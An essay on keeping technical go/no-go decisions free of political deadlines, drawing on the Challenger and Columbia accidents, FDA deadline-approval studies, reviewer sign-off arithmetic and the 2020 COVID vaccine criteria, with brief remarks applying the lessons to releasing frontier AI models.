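# Protecting Technical Go/No-Go Decisions from Political Calendars

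## How a political date reaches a technical decision

A go/no-go decision is the formal choice to proceed with a launch, release, approval or start-up, or to hold it. Space agencies make these decisions before every flight, drug regulators before a medicine goes on sale, and nuclear operators before a new reactor runs. Governments often care about the timing of the decision as well as its outcome. They promise a first flight by an anniversary or an approval before an election, and the people who must judge whether it is safe then do so knowing the promised date. The political calendar is the set of dates that come from elections, anniversaries, speeches, terms of office or public promises rather than from the state of the work. The same difficulty would arise over a state release, in which a government-run project puts into use a frontier AI model (one of the most capable of its time) that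 it has built.

The decision can go wrong in two ways. A false go allows a system to proceed when it is not safe enough, and a false stop holds back a system that is safe enough. A false go may end in wreckage and a public inquiry, while a false stop ends in a delay, and usually nobody learns whether the system would have worked.

Large programmes spread the decision over a series of gates, which a programme may not pass until a named person or body agrees that it has met stated conditions. A waiver is formal permission to proceed even though the system does not meet a requirement. Waivers are routine in engineering because some requirements turn out to be stricter than the job needs.

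The gates for a Space Shuttle launch rose through four levels, according to the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident. Contractors certified in writing that their hardware was ready. Project managers at the NASA centres reviewed the certificates and passed them to the Shuttle programme manager in Houston. About two weeks before launch, the Associate Administrator for Space Flight chaired the last readiness review, where those responsible reported the state of the system and said whether they were ready to proceed. A management team then took over for the final 48 hours and met a day before launch to close any open items.

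Judging a risk and accepting it are separate steps in such a chain. Engineers make the technical judgment of what could fail, how likely the failure is and how far the evidence can be trusted. An official accepts the risk by deciding, under his or her own name, that the purpose justifies proceeding despite the known remaining danger. That decision is managerial or political, and engineers have no special claim to it. Roger Boisjoly, who fought to stop the Challenger launch, told the Rogers Commission that he would never deny managers the right to hear an engineer and then decide. The arrangement fails when the wish to proceed biases the estimate, or when the official who decides to proceed doesn't know about the risk.

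### From the promise to the waiver

A political date can distort a technical judgement even if nobody asks an engineer to change an answer. Someone senior promises a date, often for a respectable reason such as protecting a budget, and meeting it becomes a measure of the organisation's competence. Planners work backwards from the date and leave some spare time, which faults, late deliveries and bad weather use up. Because the date does not move, managers save time by running tests in parallel or shortening them, bringing staff in over holidays and postponing checks that seem less urgent. Once the spare time has gone, every new technical problem threatens the date.

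As the date approaches, reviewers tend to stop asking whether the system is safe enough and ask instead whether it is worse than last time or breaks a written rule. The burden of proof also shifts. In an ordinary review, the programme has to show that it is ready, and a reviewer who is unsure can say so. Close to the date, a reviewer with doubts has to show that the system will fail, which is seldom possible with limited data. If a requirement still stands in the way, someone waives it or reclassifies the problem so that it does not need a waiver. The order of these steps can vary; in the Challenger case, the waivers came months before the argument over whether to launch.

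### Challenger

The commitment behind the Challenger launch was to a flight rate. In 1985 NASA published a projection of 24 flights a year by 1990, and the Rogers Commission found that even that year's nine missions had strained the system. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* reprints the Commission's view that the country's reliance on the Shuttle as its main launcher had created "relentless pressure" to fly more often.

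The weak point was a set of rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between segments of the solid rocket boosters. Since December 1982 NASA had classed them as a part that had no back-up and whose failure could destroy the vehicle. After hot gas eroded a secondary seal on a 1985 flight, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint. He then waived it for six flights in a row. According to the Rogers Commission, the two most senior officials in the launch chain, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, did not know about the constraint or the waivers. The readiness paperwork for Challenger's last flight was several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problem.

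On 27 January 1986, forecasters predicted a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) for the next morning's launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold would stiffen the rubber and slow its sealing. In a teleconference that evening, their vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. That flight had also shown the worst leakage of soot past a seal. George Hardy of Marshall replied that he was appalled but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that NASA had no launch criterion for joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights. He reasoned that with such a limit the Shuttle might not fly until April.

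Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again, with photographs and a sketch. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer in the room spoke in favor of launching. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then made the decision. At about 11 p.m. the company came back on the line, called the data inconclusive and recommended launch.

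Lund's explanation to the Rogers Commission is the plainest account in either Shuttle inquiry of a shifted burden of proof. He said that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that night it found itself trying to prove to Marshall that the motor would not work. The engineers could not prove this, and their case had gaps. Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify his concern, and someone on the call pointed out that soot had also passed a seal on a launch at 75°F. But even a more skillful argument could not have supplied the proof that the meeting seemed to require. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, observed that Boisjoly could not have shown that all the seals would fail, because five of them did not.

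Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January, killing its crew of seven. No one with the authority to accept the O-ring risk had accepted it. Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at 11:30 the night before about rough seas in the booster recovery area, but did not mention the O-rings. He later maintained that his own level had properly resolved the issue and that it broke no launch rule. Moore, Aldrich, the launch director and the director of the Kennedy Space Center all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer."

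A simpler explanation was the rumour that officials wanted Christa McAuliffe, the teacher on board, in orbit when President Reagan mentioned her in his State of the Union address, scheduled for 28 January. The inquiry questioned those who had made the launch decision and concluded that they had acted without outside intervention. Senator Ernest Hollings complained that Rogers should have pursued the rumour more aggressively (Los Angeles Times, 1986). It still circulates, though American Heritage's *Did The White House Trigger The Challenger Catastrophe?* (2024) goes no further than "quite possibly" in linking the launch to the speech. The testimony largely explains the decision without the rumour. The reversal happened between Marshall and its contractor, and a call from Washington to the top of the launch chain would have reached people who did not know there was an objection to overrule.

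### Columbia

The date in the Columbia case was explicit, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces it from its origin. In 2001 the International Space Station was late and over budget. NASA was, in the Board's phrase, "on probation" with the White House and Congress, and had to prove that it could keep to a schedule. Its plan to regain credibility centred on 19 February 2004, when a Shuttle was to carry up Node 2, a module that would complete the core of the American part of the Station. If NASA missed that date, it risked losing support for expanding the Station any further. The new NASA Administrator, Sean O'Keefe, had proposed the Station management plan while at the White House budget office.

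By all accounts the date was realistic when NASA approved it, and managers assumed that they could move it if they had to. The schedule margin shrank after technical problems grounded the whole fleet in the summer of 2002, because Station missions had to fly in a fixed order and a delay to one pushed back the next. By late that summer NASA needed to prepare and launch ten flights in under sixteen months. More than half the slides in the monthly briefing to O'Keefe covered the remaining days of margin, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the target date. Managers reduced some testing, planned work over the winter holidays and arranged for a third shift. In December 2002 they showed O'Keefe a slide that put the most probable launch date between 19 March and 19 April but kept the target at 19 February.

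Foam insulation had been breaking off the Shuttle's external fuel tank since the first flight, although the design requirements prohibited it. On 7 October 2002, a piece about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off during the launch of Atlantis and struck a booster. NASA's photographic analysts recommended that the programme declare an In-Flight Anomaly, which would have obliged a NASA organisation to resolve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. The programme had done so for every earlier foam loss it had detected from the same part of the tank. This time managers assigned an "action" to study the cause. An action carried no such requirement, so no one had to waive it. The study was due on 5 December, although the next flight was scheduled for 10 November, and managers later moved the due date until after Columbia's planned return.

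At the readiness review on 31 October, the tank project argued that the chance of losing foam was no higher or lower than on previous flights. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later responded that the project could as accurately have called the chance just as high. Engineers and managers had come to compare each flight with the last one instead of with the original requirement. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept events that are not supposed to happen because each safe landing makes them seem normal. Feynman had described the same habit with the O-rings. The design did not allow for erosion, but people took it as evidence of safety because earlier flights had survived it.

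At the end of the review, participants agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk", although the tank project had said that it was not a safety-of-flight issue. By NASA's definition, "no safety-of-flight issue" meant that the threat posed no danger to crew or vehicle, which is a technical judgement. "Accepted risk" meant that the danger was real, fully understood and unlikely to recur, and that the programme would tolerate it. The Board later found that foam came off that part of the tank on roughly one flight in ten, and that NASA did not understand why, so the case hardly met the definition. In practice the programme had come to use the two terms almost interchangeably, and the flight went ahead with the foam classed as an accepted risk.

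NASA's safety staff did not push back either. The headquarters safety office told the October review that it estimated a 99 percent chance that foam would not come off the same place again, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board dismissed as sleight of hand. The Board had expected to find safety staff deeply engaged at every level of Shuttle management, but found them silent. It attributed this partly to funding. Congress's auditors had warned in 1990 that safety offices at the NASA centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee, and this was still true in 2003.

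Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. Foam hit its left wing 82 seconds after liftoff, and on 1 February hot gas entered through the damage during re-entry and destroyed the orbiter, killing its crew of seven. This flight was not going to the Station, but the programme planned to refit Columbia for Station flights as soon as it landed. While it was in orbit, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, asked about the foam mainly because of what it might mean for the next launch. She reread the October rationale and called it "lousy" in an e-mail, though she had not questioned it when she attended the review that accepted it.

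It is harder to settle how much of this the date caused. Senior managers told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that there had been no undue pressure. The workforce said the opposite, and the Board found that the weight of evidence supported them. Cowing (2003), in *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report*, quotes the Board's chairman, Admiral Harold Gehman, as saying that the split was complete, "to a person" on each side. The Board wrote that the commitment to the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the October foam strike and then Columbia's. The evidence for this is circumstantial, consisting of the timing, the briefing charts and interviews, but pressure that managers sincerely deny would leave little other evidence. The habit also continued after the accident. At a September 2003 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia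 Accident Investigation Board Report* (2004), the committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, worried that NASA "may already be rushing to meet unrealistic launch dates" for the Shuttle's return.

### Deadlines that are physically real

Only some deadlines are political. A spacecraft bound for Mars has to leave within a few weeks when the planets are suitably placed, or wait about 26 months for the next chance. The Shuttle managers of 2002 also faced a deadline of this kind. A crew on the Station was waiting for the November flight to bring it home, and if that flight slipped beyond early December, the crew would pass 180 days in orbit, the limit that flight surgeons, the astronaut office and the international partners had agreed on. To tell which kind a deadline is, one can ask what happens after it passes. A crew's exposure keeps growing after 180 days, whereas missing the 19 February 2004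 date would have meant an awkward meeting between NASA and its funders.

That meeting might have been costly, and political dates can carry losses. But in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's account, planners protected the assembly schedule by relaxing the limit on Station stays. They let projected stays drift to 205 days or more and kept the Node 2 target date.

A real deadline makes an unnecessary delay more harmful, but it doesn't change the probability that a seal or a wing panel will fail. The official who accepts the risk should therefore weigh the harm from delay, and the engineers should be able to estimate the risk without considering that harm.

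### The kinds of protection available

Each arrangement meant to secure that separation addresses a failure in these two cases. One is to set the criteria well before the date. Thiokol's 53-degree limit looked like an obstruction because the company proposed it the night before launch. The launch director told the Rogers Commission that he would not have launched below 53 degrees if he had had that information.

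Another safeguard is to give control of requirements and waivers to people whose budget and promotion do not depend on the project. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* recommended this when it called for an independent technical authority. Mulloy could impose a constraint and lift it six times because he held both powers.

The readiness review can also include a formal dissent rule, which requires that someone record a disagreement, take it to a higher official and get an answer. Asking for objections is not enough. At the end of the Challenger teleconference, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. NASA's 2024 decision to bring Boeing's Starliner capsule home without its crew is a recent case for judging how well such a review can work.

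An agency writes all of these rules for itself and can relax them. A legislature can put a test or an approval into statute, so that a programme manager cannot waive it. It can also create a statutory safety board, which reviews or investigates safety from outside the programme. Congress set up one such board, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. The panel was in place before both Shuttle accidents, but it could only advise NASA, not stop a launch.

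## What deadlines do to error rates, and how many sign-offs to require

Two Shuttle accidents can show how a date distorts a decision, but not how often this happens. Measuring the frequency requires many similar decisions, some made close to a date and some well away from one, and a record of how each turned out. Drug approvals come closest to meeting these requirements. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on new drugs one at a time to a published timetable, and doctors and manufacturers report harm the drugs later cause. These dates are review targets, month-ends and holidays rather than elections or anniversaries, but they too arrive whether or not the evidence is ready.

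### The FDA's review clock

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under that year's Prescription Drug User Fee Act, drug companies would pay fees to fund more reviewers, and in return the FDA would aim to finish urgent ("priority") reviews in six months and ordinary ones in twelve, reduced to ten after 1997. If the FDA missed the date for more than one application in ten, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars that paid its staff. A drug that had already missed its date no longer counted towards the target, so the FDA had much less reason to hurry it.

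Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved just before these deadlines were more likely to run into safety problems once on sale. The FDA's own count covered 314 new drugs it received between 1993 and 2004. It approved 88 of them in the last two months before a deadline, and five of those (5.7%) later left the market for safety reasons, compared with six of the other 226 (2.7%). Later, 11.4% of the deadline drugs and 8.4% of the rest received new boxed warnings, the most serious kind on a US drug label. Neither gap was statistically significant. If deadlines made no difference, chance would produce a gap in withdrawals at least that large about one time in five.

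These figures are weak evidence for or against an effect. The withdrawal rate was twice as high among the deadline drugs, but that excess amounts to fewer than three drugs. With only eleven withdrawals in all, a statistical test would probably miss a real doubling.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a larger team (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) used a longer run of data, covering 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. They first checked whether deadlines had changed the timing of approvals by estimating, for each month of a review, the chance that the FDA would approve a drug that was still waiting. Under the six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times higher in month six than in month four, and by month eight it had dropped nearly twelvefold. Reviews from before the 1992 law show no such peak. For ordinary drugs the peak came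 in month twelve, and it moved to month ten when the deadline did, which is hard to explain by anything except the deadline.

Carpenter and colleagues then compared 337 drugs from the deadline years, adjusting for the disease, the year of submission, the priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same condition and the company's experience. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later boxed warning were 3.27 times those for drugs approved at other times, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The second figure is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare, and its standard error implies a range from about 1.5 to about 32. The results varied somewhat with the choice of statistical model, but the deadline drugs did not do significantly better than the others in any version.

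Two later studies disagree about whether safety problems are more common after approvals near a deadline. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of nearly twelve years. They counted withdrawals, new boxed warnings and official safety communications together, and found these events 1.9 times as frequent after near-deadline approvals (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, used an internal FDA database of 219 drugs and found no association between the timing of review and either boxed warnings or safety withdrawals. RAPS, which covers regulatory affairs, identified the researchers as FDA officials,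 so they had an interest in the answer as well as access to the agency's own records.

The studies differ in ways that could account for some of the conflict. Schick and colleagues left out biological medicines and safety communications, and safety communications made up almost half of the 123 events that Downing and colleagues counted. The studies also aren't independent, since they all draw on much the same US approvals of the 1990s and 2000s. The evidence favours some rise in safety problems near a deadline. A rough doubling is a safer estimate than a sevenfold increase, though even that might not hold up in a better dataset.

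A deadline could make a drug more dangerous, even though the molecule stays the same, partly because reviewers also settle the dose, the warnings and the list of patients who should not take it. They usually settle the label last. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, which Carpenter and colleagues cite, FDA staff worried about having too little time for this stage. Drugs under the deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee, the panel of outside experts that the agency consults on difficult cases. Drugs approved right at the deadline may have been even less likely to do so, but that result was significant in only one of two models.

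The incentives also favour haste, because everyone can see a missed deadline and the penalty comes soon, while a poor decision takes years to come to light, if it ever does. Among the drugs that Downing and colleagues followed, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years, slightly longer than a US presidential term.

### Approvals before holidays and year-ends

In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) looked for the effect of calendar dates that, unlike the FDA's review clock, carry no penalty. They collected 3,312 US drug approvals from 1980 to 2016 and another 4,871 from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 15% of US approvals and 21% of those elsewhere, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly across months. In the United States, approvals were 45.5% higher in the last ten days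 of a month than in the other ten-day periods.

As far as the three economists knew, no regulator in the sample had a calendar-year quota. The FDA reports its output by a fiscal year that ends in September, so a push to improve the official figures would show up then. The holiday pattern is more telling, because approvals rose in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States but not abroad, and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries but not in the West. Cohen and colleagues call this "desk-clearing", meaning that officials want to start the next period without a backlog.

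They then matched the approvals to reports of adverse effects, which only the American and European regulators could supply. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports than other drugs approved for the same disease in the same year. The European estimate is solid, but the American one is significant only at the 10% level with all the controls included. For month-end approvals, the American result is firm and the European one is weaker. The December excess also grew in busier Decembers. When December's share of the year's US approvals rose by nine percentage points, reports per December drug rose by about 10%.

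The data allow a partial test of two innocent explanations for the December excess in adverse effects. December drugs were no more novel than others in their chemistry or biological target, which is evidence against the idea that regulators save their hardest cases for the end of the year. Companies might also time weak applications to fall due in December in the hope of a lenient review, so Cohen and colleagues worked out when the FDA would have decided on each US drug approved after 1998 if it had kept exactly to its targets. Drugs due in December had no more adverse effects than the rest. Drugs that the FDA actually approved in December did have more, which suggests that something about that month's reviews was responsible.

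Their estimate of deaths deserves more caution. They multiply 77 December approvals a year by about 1,200 reports per drug, count 20% of the result as excess, and apply the 7.6% share of US reports that involve a death. That gives about 1,400 deaths a year, and other assumptions raise the figure to 9,000. But an adverse-event report records only a suspicion that a drug did harm. Many real cases go unreported, some reported cases have another cause, and popular drugs collect more reports because more people take them. The US results held after controlling for market size, but the death toll is still best read as an illustration of scale.

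### What the drug studies leave open

Nobody assigned drugs to deadlines at random, so none of this work can prove that the date caused the harm. The rival explanation that is hardest to dismiss is that difficult applications take longer. A straightforward drug may clear review early, while one that raises doubts stays under review until the deadline forces a decision. The second drug would then have more problems later, however careful its reviewers were. Consistent with this explanation, Downing and colleagues found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the others, so speed alone doesn't seem to be the danger. The December study is less open to this objection because it checked due dates, but it can't rule out every difference between the drugs.

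The studies also have no data on the opposite mistake, wrongly rejecting a drug, because they all cover only approved drugs. Cohen and colleagues could not observe when regulators turned applications down. A deadline might rush some rejections too. A later boxed warning does not prove a false go, because in many cases the right decision may have been to approve the drug with a better label.

Some defenders of the 1992 law cite *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, in which Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found no significant difference in the rate of boxed warnings between drugs approved before and after the law. That is reassuring about the law as a whole, which paid for extra reviewers as well as setting deadlines. But the approvals that clustered just before the deadline could still have been worse than the others, since an improvement elsewhere could hide them in the average.

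### The arithmetic of signatures

The usual response to a bad approval is to require another signature. C. F. Larry Heimann's *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993), an article in the *American Political Science Review*, analyses the effect of doing this with a distinction from reliability engineering. Components in series must all work for the system to work, while components in parallel need only one that works. Heimann applied this distinction to the offices that approve a launch. Adding an office makes a false go less likely and a false stop more likely when every office must agree, and has the opposite effect when any single office can approve.

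Suppose each reviewer misses a share *m* of unsafe cases and wrongly stops a share *f* of safe ones. If *n* reviewers must all agree and they err independently, an unsafe system gets through only if they all miss the fault, which has probability *m*ⁿ. A safe system is stopped if any of them objects, which has probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For example, suppose each reviewer misses 20% of unsafe cases and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones. Requiring three reviewers to agree, instead of relying on one, cuts false goes from 20% to 0.8% (0.2³) but raises false stops from 10% to 27.1% (1 − 0.9³). Error rates for the same three reviewers would be very different under other voting rules.

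| Rule for proceeding | Unsafe cases that go ahead | Safe cases that stop |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| All three must agree | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Two of the three must agree | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Any one of the three may approve | 48.8% | 0.1% |

The two-out-of-three rule is less likely than a single reviewer to approve an unsafe system or to reject a safe one. Requiring unanimity gives far more protection against a false go, but it also rejects more than a quarter of the safe systems.

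### When the same pressure reaches every reviewer

The 0.8% figure assumes that the three people signing off err independently, which is unlikely if they work for the same manager, read the same slides and know the same promised date. Suppose that shared pressure makes all three approve regardless of the evidence in one case out of ten, and that they err independently, as before, in the other nine. The rate of false goes is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008, or about 10.7%, some thirteen times what the organisation thinks it has achieved.

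Almost all of that comes from the shared pressure, so more signatures of the same kind hardly reduce it. If all the reviewers give way together, false goes can never drop below 10%, however many reviewers there are. Adding a reviewer whom the pressure does not reach helps. The next table keeps the same error rates and one-in-ten chance of pressure, and changes only who signs. An "insider" gives way under pressure, while an "outsider" reviews as usual.

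| Who must agree | Unsafe cases that go ahead | Safe cases that stop |
|---|---|---|
| Three insiders | 10.7% | 24.4% |
| Four insiders | 10.1% | 31.0% |
| Three insiders and one outsider | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| Two insiders and one outsider | 2.7% | 25.4% |

Adding a fourth insider cuts false goes by about half a percentage point but raises false stops by more than six points. Replacing one of the three original insiders with an outsider cuts false goes by three-quarters and raises false stops by one point. The outsider in this example misses as many faults as the insiders do, so the whole gain comes from not feeling the same deadline.

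Independence is a matter of degree. If the outsider also gives way half the time under pressure, false goes in the last row rise back to 6.7%. So it matters who pays the outsider, who can remove them, and whether their superiors have promised the same date. Reviewers can also make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence. If a clinical trial is too small to reveal a rare side effect, everyone who reviews it will miss that effect, even if they are under no pressure. In the approvals before Challenger, the upper levels relied on paperwork that left out the O-ring problem, so their signatures provided no further check on it.

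Extra signatures can do harm if each signatory checks less carefully because others will also check. Suppose each reviewer's miss rate rises from 20% to 40% when a third reviewer joins. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the share of unsafe cases that get through would rise from 4% with two reviewers to 6.4% with three.

The drug evidence gives this arithmetic some practical support. The FDA consulted its outside advisory committees less once it had deadlines to meet, so the deadlines may have weakened a check that did not depend on them. Cohen and colleagues suggest putting drugs approved just before a year-end or a holiday into a "holding-tank" for a second look in early January, before they go on sale. The same officials could do the second review, because the deadline would have passed. Cohen and colleagues also propose capping any month's approvals at twice the average of the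 previous eleven months. That would spread out the work, but it could also delay a drug just because it came late in a busy month.

### What a false stop costs

False stops also harm people, which is a reason not to add vetoes freely. Patients can die waiting for a good drug to be approved, just as they can die from taking a bad one, but no database records deaths from waiting as regulatory failures. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure the benefits of earlier approval. They note that if regulators are generally too cautious, a hasty December review might do more good than harm, although that would be an argument for looser standards all year, not only before the holidays. Carpenter and colleagues likewise accept that the FDA's deadlines may have brought a net benefit. The harm from waiting is more obvious in an emergency, as it was in the 2020 decision on COVID-19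 vaccines.

Whether another veto is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe proposals are, how much worse a false go is than a false stop, and how much the new reviewer changes the rate of each error. Suppose one proposal in ten is unsafe and the reviewers are independent, with the error rates used above. Adding a second reviewer prevents 16 false goes per hundred unsafe cases but adds 9 false stops per hundred safe ones. Since safe cases are nine times as common, the second reviewer is worthwhile if a false go is more than about 5 times as bad as a false stop. The threshold rises to about 23 times for the third reviewer and about 103 times for the fourth.

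Shared pressure of the kind described above does not change those thresholds, because when everyone gives way, another insider's veto neither prevents false gos nor causes false stops. Adding an outsider as a fourth signatory to three insiders is worthwhile if a false go is more than about 8 times as harmful as a false stop, compared with 103 times for a fourth insider.

These numbers are invented, and real reviewers' error rates are unknown, but the pattern does not depend on the exact values. Each further reviewer of the same kind catches fewer unsafe cases than the last, because fewer are left to catch, but still stops a good share of the safe ones. Fewer vetoes are better when unsafe proposals are rare, when delay does serious damage, or when a mistake is mild and can be quickly undone. A regulator can withdraw a medicine, although it cannot undo the harm already done. A further independent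 veto is easier to justify when a government plans to put an AI model's weights on the internet, because it cannot get the copies back.

A very strict gate may also become less strict over time. If one proposal in ten is unsafe and three independent reviewers must all approve each one, the gate could hold up more than a quarter of the safe systems, and about seven in ten of its stops would be false alarms. Managers who have seen that many false alarms will have a respectable reason to ask for a waiver, and they will be most likely to ask when the promised date is close.

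## Fixing the criteria before the date: the 2020 vaccine decision

If an agency publishes its evidence requirements before anyone knows the results, late waivers become harder to request. People can argue about the requirements on their merits at that stage because they don't yet know whether their own project will be held back. Once the results are in, anyone who wants a lower standard has to ask for it openly. Thiokol's 53-degree limit for Challenger lacked this protection because it came too late. Some AI developers now use the same method by publishing capability thresholds in advance.

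A usable criterion is measurable, so that two people with the same data reach the same answer, and public, so that outsiders notice if it changes. It also needs a named decider, or a dispute about the evidence will turn into a dispute about whose opinion counts. Some criteria turn out to be wrong, so it should be possible to change them, but every change should be recorded with a date and a reason.

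In 2020, the FDA had to keep a presidential election from influencing its decision on the first COVID-19 vaccine in the US. It authorized the vaccine that December through an emergency use authorization, which allows people to receive an unapproved product during a declared emergency. The law requires a reasonable belief that the product "may be effective" and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks, but it sets no numerical threshold for either condition.

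### Plasma in August

The legal standard gave little protection that summer. The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a Democratic-led panel, reconstructed the events in an August 2022 report, using e-mails, text messages and an interview with Stephen Hahn, the FDA commissioner in 2020. In August 2020 the FDA was considering an authorization for convalescent plasma, which comes from the blood of recovered patients. Officials at the National Institutes of Health thought the evidence of benefit was too weak, and the FDA decided to collect more. President Trump reportedly wanted the authorization by Friday 21 August, before the Republican convention opened the following Monday, because otherwise "it doesn't matter."

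The FDA authorised convalescent plasma for emergency use on Sunday 23 August. At a White House press conference that day, FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn claimed that plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 sick patients. The figure was a relative improvement in survival among some patients, compared with others who had received plasma with lower antibody levels. Hahn apologised the next day. Nobody had decided beforehand how large a benefit plasma needed to show, so no one could show that the data fell short of a set threshold.

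### The vaccine standard and the companies' pledge

In June the FDA had decided that a vaccine must reduce cases by at least 50% compared with a placebo. The lower end of the confidence interval also had to be above 30%, so that a lucky result in a small trial would not pass. Over the summer the agency decided that companies should follow their volunteers for a median of at least two months after the last dose, which meant that at least half of them had to have reached two months. Hahn told the Select Subcommittee that the FDA informally told manufacturers about the follow-up period while they were still setting up their trials.

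Krause and Gruber (2020), two senior FDA vaccine officials, explained the choice of two months in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Side effects that a vaccine could plausibly cause generally begin within six weeks, so two months leaves some time to notice and assess them. Early antibodies peak within about four weeks of vaccination, so a vaccine with only brief effects might start to fail in the second month. Two months was already a concession to the emergency, since the FDA generally wanted at least six months of safety data for full approval and the World Health Organization had proposed three months of efficacy data for its own emergency listing.

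On 6 August, Trump said he was "optimistic" that a vaccine would be ready by the election on 3 November, according to SouthGATV's *9 vaccine makers sign safety pledge in race for Covid-19 vaccine*. Around the end of the month, Hahn said in an interview that the FDA could consider authorizing a vaccine before its large trial was complete. On 8 September, the chief executives of nine companies responded with a joint pledge, reported in Dyer's *BMJ* article *Pharma companies promise not to bow to political pressure*. They promised to apply only after a Phase 3 trial, the large final stage of testing, had demonstrated safety and efficacy.

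The full text of the pledge, which BGR reproduced, committed the companies to trials that met the requirements of regulators "such as FDA." If the White House had made the FDA lower its requirements, a company could have applied early without breaking the pledge.

### The blocked guidance

The FDA sent its formal guidance to the White House budget office on 21 September, according to The New York Times' *White House Blocks New Coronavirus Vaccine Guidelines*. Nobody yet knew whether any of the vaccines worked, but anyone could work out from the trials' public start dates that requiring two months of follow-up would rule out an authorization before the election. The FDA had published its efficacy threshold in June, before the trials had start dates that made such a calculation possible. To avoid this kind of fight, an agency has to publish a criterion before people know the result and before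 they can tell how the criterion will affect the date.

Mark Meadows, the White House chief of staff, was among the officials who objected to the 60 days. He reportedly told Hahn on 23 September that the White House would not sign off, and that evening Trump called the guidance "a political move" that the White House "may or may not approve." According to the Associated Press (2020), the White House argued that the standard could unreasonably delay vaccines. Hahn refused to change it, partly because he believed the press would report any change, which would further reduce confidence in the vaccines. Newspapers had already reported the two-month figure, so it had some of the protection of a published criterion before the FDA formally published it.

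Peter Marks, who directed the FDA centre responsible for vaccines, had another way to publish the two-month standard. The agency was preparing a briefing paper for its vaccine advisory committee, and Marks circulated an appendix summarising the FDA's advice to manufacturers. The appendix stated the standard in the same words as the blocked guidance. On 6 October the FDA posted the paper without asking for approval, although Hahn told the White House it was coming. Later that day Meadows called Hahn to say the FDA could release the formal guidance too.

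Two administration officials denied that there had been a block and described an ordinary review, according to KUNC's *FDA Releases Long-Awaited COVID-19 Vaccine Guidance* (2020). Hahn's testimony and the text messages make that hard to believe. It is less clear why the White House changed its mind. The clearance, which Zimmer and Weiland (2020) called an apparent "abrupt reversal" in the *New York Times*, came a day after the newspaper had reported the block. The news story and the FDA's posting came too close together to separate their effects.

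### Counting the days

Pfizer and the German company BioNTech enrolled the first volunteers in their trial on 27 July, with the two doses 21 days apart. The earliest second doses were due on 17 August, and the first volunteers reached 60 days of follow-up on 16 October, 18 days before the election. But the criterion was a median, so half of the volunteers had to reach 60 days, and enrolment took months.

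The next table works backwards from election day. The third column is based on an assumed three-week FDA review of the application, which is how long the review eventually took. The last column shows what actually happened, with the first two dates estimated from the FDA's follow-up figures.

| Step | Follow-up complete on election day | Authorization on election day | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
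| Half of volunteers have had a first dose | 14 August | 24 July | about 29 August |
| Half have had a second dose | 4 September | 14 August | about 19 September |
| Median follow-up reaches two months | 3 November | 13 October | about 14 November |
| Company applies | – | 13 October | 20 November |
| FDA authorizes | – | 3 November | 11 December |

For the FDA to authorize the vaccine by election day, half of the volunteers would have needed their first injection by 24 July, three days before the trial began. The FDA later counted two months as eight weeks, but that moves the date only to 28 July. Even authorizing the vaccine on the day the application arrived would not have solved the problem, because half of the volunteers would still have had to join within 18 days of the start.

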